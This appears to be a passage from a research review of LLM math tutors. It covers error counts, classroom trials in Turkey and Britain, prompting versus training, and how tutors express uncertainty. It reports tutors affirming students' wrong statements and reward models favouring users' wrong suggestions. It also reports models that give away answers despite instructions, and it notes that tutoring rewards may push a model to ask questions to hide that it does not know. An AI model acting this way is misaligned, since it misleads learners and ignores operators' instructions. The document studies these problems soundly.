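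Tio and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to count the replies in which a tutor affirmed or failed to correct a student's error. They call these replies "Agreeable Inaccuracies" and blame rewards that favor encouragement over correction.

| Model | Errors found | Words checked | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their trained tutor | 40 | 148,063 | 0.27 |
| TutorRL | 9 | 22,880 | 0.39 |
| SocraticLM | 83 | 134,749 | 0.62 |
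| Qwen before tutoring training | 1 | 679 | 1.47 |

The counts show that all three trained tutors sometimes accept false statements, but not that training made this more common. The untrained Qwen model's rate is based on one error in 679 words, so a second error would have doubled it. GPT-4.1 also did the counting alone. A fair comparison would give every model the same student errors to respond to.

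This kind of agreement resembles the sycophancy that Fein and colleagues found in reward models, which often favored a user's wrong suggestion. Eduardo's factual check addresses it by failing any conversation in which the tutor confirms an error, but this works only if the judge notices the error.

### Trials with real students

Simulated students can't show whether people learn, because a language model doesn't form lasting memories from the conversation in its context. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues didn't test their tutors on real students, and neither did Macina and colleagues. The best evidence on learning comes from trials of other systems.

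The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It had three groups and nearly 1,000 students in all, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practiced mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and was designed to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and other traditional resources. The trial ran in about 50 classrooms, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

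KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results compared with the control group.

| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) concludes that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". They got more problems right during practice but did worse on their own than students who had never had the tool.

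GPT Tutor largely prevented that harm, but its students learned no more than the control group, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. This is strong evidence against judging a tutor by how well students perform with its help. The student-success term in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward has the same weakness, because the student model can still see the tutor's help during its test. Macina and colleagues' test, which uses a new problem and hides the tutor's words, is closer to the exam in Turkey.

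LearnLM did better in a British trial, though with a different design. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on 165 secondary school students who used the mathematics platform Eedi. The platform randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor or LearnLM. Seventeen expert tutors supervised LearnLM and took responsibility for everything it sent.

Students who worked with supervised LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a novel problem than those who worked with a human tutor alone. On the other measures, LearnLM's results were at least as good as the human tutors'. The trial tested LearnLM under expert supervision, so it doesn't show how the model would perform unsupervised. The researchers call the trial exploratory, and it can't be compared directly with the trial in Turkey, where the control group had no tutor.

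Other trials have had mixed results. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 88 studies published up to August 2026 and cites several in which structured tutoring improved learning. In one, a randomized trial, Kestin and colleagues report that an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class. In a five-month high school study by Chung and colleagues, students used an AI tutor with practice problems in either a fixed order or one that adapted to their progress. The adaptive group did better on an unassisted final exam.

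Adak and colleagues also describe less encouraging results. A tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley increased students' engagement but didn't significantly improve short-term learning compared with reading. Students with long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, didn't automatically have substantial tutoring conversations with it.

Only 10 of the 88 studies measured learning in real people, and only one met the survey's strict standard for testing transfer to new material or memory after a delay. Good scores for teaching style are therefore much more common than evidence that students remember what they were taught. Many of the other studies had different aims, such as building a simulated student, so the low counts don't show that the remaining tutors failed.

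### A separate model, a mode or a prompt

Many people use the same assistant both to get answers and to learn. A study mode is a setting that makes the assistant guide a student through a problem instead of solving it. Developers can build one by adding instructions to the prompt, by training a single model to behave differently in each mode, or by passing the conversation to a separately trained tutor model.

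Prompting a model to tutor is the easiest option, but some models don't follow the prompt. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested 11 models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on 17 questions that middle school students might ask while programming a virtual robot. The prompt told the models not to give away answers. On the eight questions that tested this, scores ranged from 6% for gpt-oss-20b and OLMo 3 7B to 81% for three other models.

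Gpt-oss-20b scored reasonably well on most of the other criteria, so it apparently understood the problems. Lane and Kageler call its behavior a "helpfulness compulsion" and suspect preference training caused it, but they didn't compare versions of the model with different training. A model specialized in writing code also did poorly, scoring 52% overall, so programming skill evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to teach programming.

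Lane and Kageler revised their prompt to instruct the models to acknowledge what was working, build on the student's earlier attempts and guide the student toward the fix. Ten of the 11 models scored 6.6 to 16.2 points higher with the revised prompt. Accuracy barely changed, although the new prompt also contained extra facts about the robot. The 6% scores for giving hints came from tests with this prompt, so some models kept giving answers despite the instructions.

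Macina and colleagues compared prompting with training more directly. They tested their 27B tutor, the model it was trained from and Claude Opus 4.8 in 100 simulated conversations. They used a plain prompt and one that told the models how the benchmark would score them. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Prompt | Step-by-step guidance | Rigor | Avoiding too much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 27B model | Plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
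| Original 27B model | With scoring criteria | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Eduardo-27B | Plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Eduardo-27B | With scoring criteria | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With scoring criteria | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With the plain prompt, the trained tutor was much better than the original model and gave better guidance than Claude. The detailed prompt closed most of the gap between the trained and original models, and Claude then scored well above both on rigor. A capable general model with good instructions may teach as well as a smaller model trained to tutor. However, the detailed prompt described the benchmark's criteria, so part of the improvement may come from telling the models how they would be graded.

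Training still has practical advantages. A tutor that behaves well without detailed instructions is less likely to start giving answers when a developer forgets a rule. With the plain prompt, Eduardo-27B also used about 155 tokens of hidden reasoning per turn, compared with about 970 for the original model, so students would wait less for each reply.

A separate tutor is less suitable when a student needs an answer. Eduardo's reward penalizes giving away the solution even after several failed hints, when Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators preferred giving it. A parent checking finished homework would also want the answer immediately. Keeping the tutor separate protects the general assistant from learning to withhold answers and from any loss of accuracy, but the system then has to choose which model should reply.

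A single model with two trained modes would avoid that handover. The main risk is that the modes interfere with each other. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model for several penalties, and it adapted less than separately trained copies. Moon's cautious models lost their caution when asked for a short reply. A tutoring mode could fail similarly when a student writes "just tell me quickly", so developers should test it with such requests. Neither experiment involved tutoring, and none of these studies trained the same model both as a separate tutor and as an assistant with a tutoring mode.

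Another option is to give the language model only part of the job. In their main experiment, Tio and colleagues asked models to guide a simulated student through a whole topic in at most 100 turns. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 3% of sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in 23%. Both succeeded every time when the researchers told them how much practice the student still needed on each subtopic, so their main difficulty was inferring this from the conversation. When a small program chose the next subtopic and TutorRL held the conversation, 82% of sessions succeeded. The simulated student followed a simple formula for learning, so real students would probably be harder to guide.

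These designs help only the students who use them, and a student with a deadline can switch off study mode or open another chatbot. The practice results in Turkey show why that would be tempting.

### Whether tutors become more honest about uncertainty

A tutor can withhold an answer without revealing whether it knows it. A tutor that has solved an equation and one that has no idea how to solve it could both ask, "What does the 3 multiply?" The student can't tell from the question which tutor knows the answer, and neither can a judge that checks only whether the tutor gave away the solution. A tutoring reward could even teach a model to ask questions instead of admitting that it doesn't know the answer.

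Eduardo's factual check encourages some caution, because one false statement fails a conversation. A tutor that makes five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has a 77% chance of passing, compared with 95% if it makes only one. The tutor can therefore reduce its risk by making fewer claims, which is easy to do by asking questions, but it gains nothing by telling the student how sure it is.

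The results fit this distinction, and they give no sign that training the strongest model, the 27B, to tutor also made it more truthful. In full conversations on new problems, a judge's rating of its teaching rose from 4.20 to 4.50 out of 5 after training, while its rating for factual correctness fell from 4.77 to 4.56. The factual ratings for single replies in recorded conversations hardly changed. The smaller models' factual ratings did improve, but their conversations before training were unreliable, so those improvements are hard to interpret.

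*PEARL* scores accuracy but has no separate score for expressing justified doubt. The judges used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues check whether the tutor gives helpful guidance and whether it leaks answers. Researchers could test whether such tutors admit their limits by giving them problems the tutors usually get wrong and counting how often they warn the student that they might be wrong. Developers could then add a reward for accurate confidence, like the one Damani and colleagues used for answers.

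A tutor that admits doubt can still help a student. If it isn't sure which line is wrong, it could say so and suggest putting *x* = 16/3 back into 3(*x* + 2). The result is 22, not 18, so the student would see that the answer is wrong without relying on the tutor's judgment.
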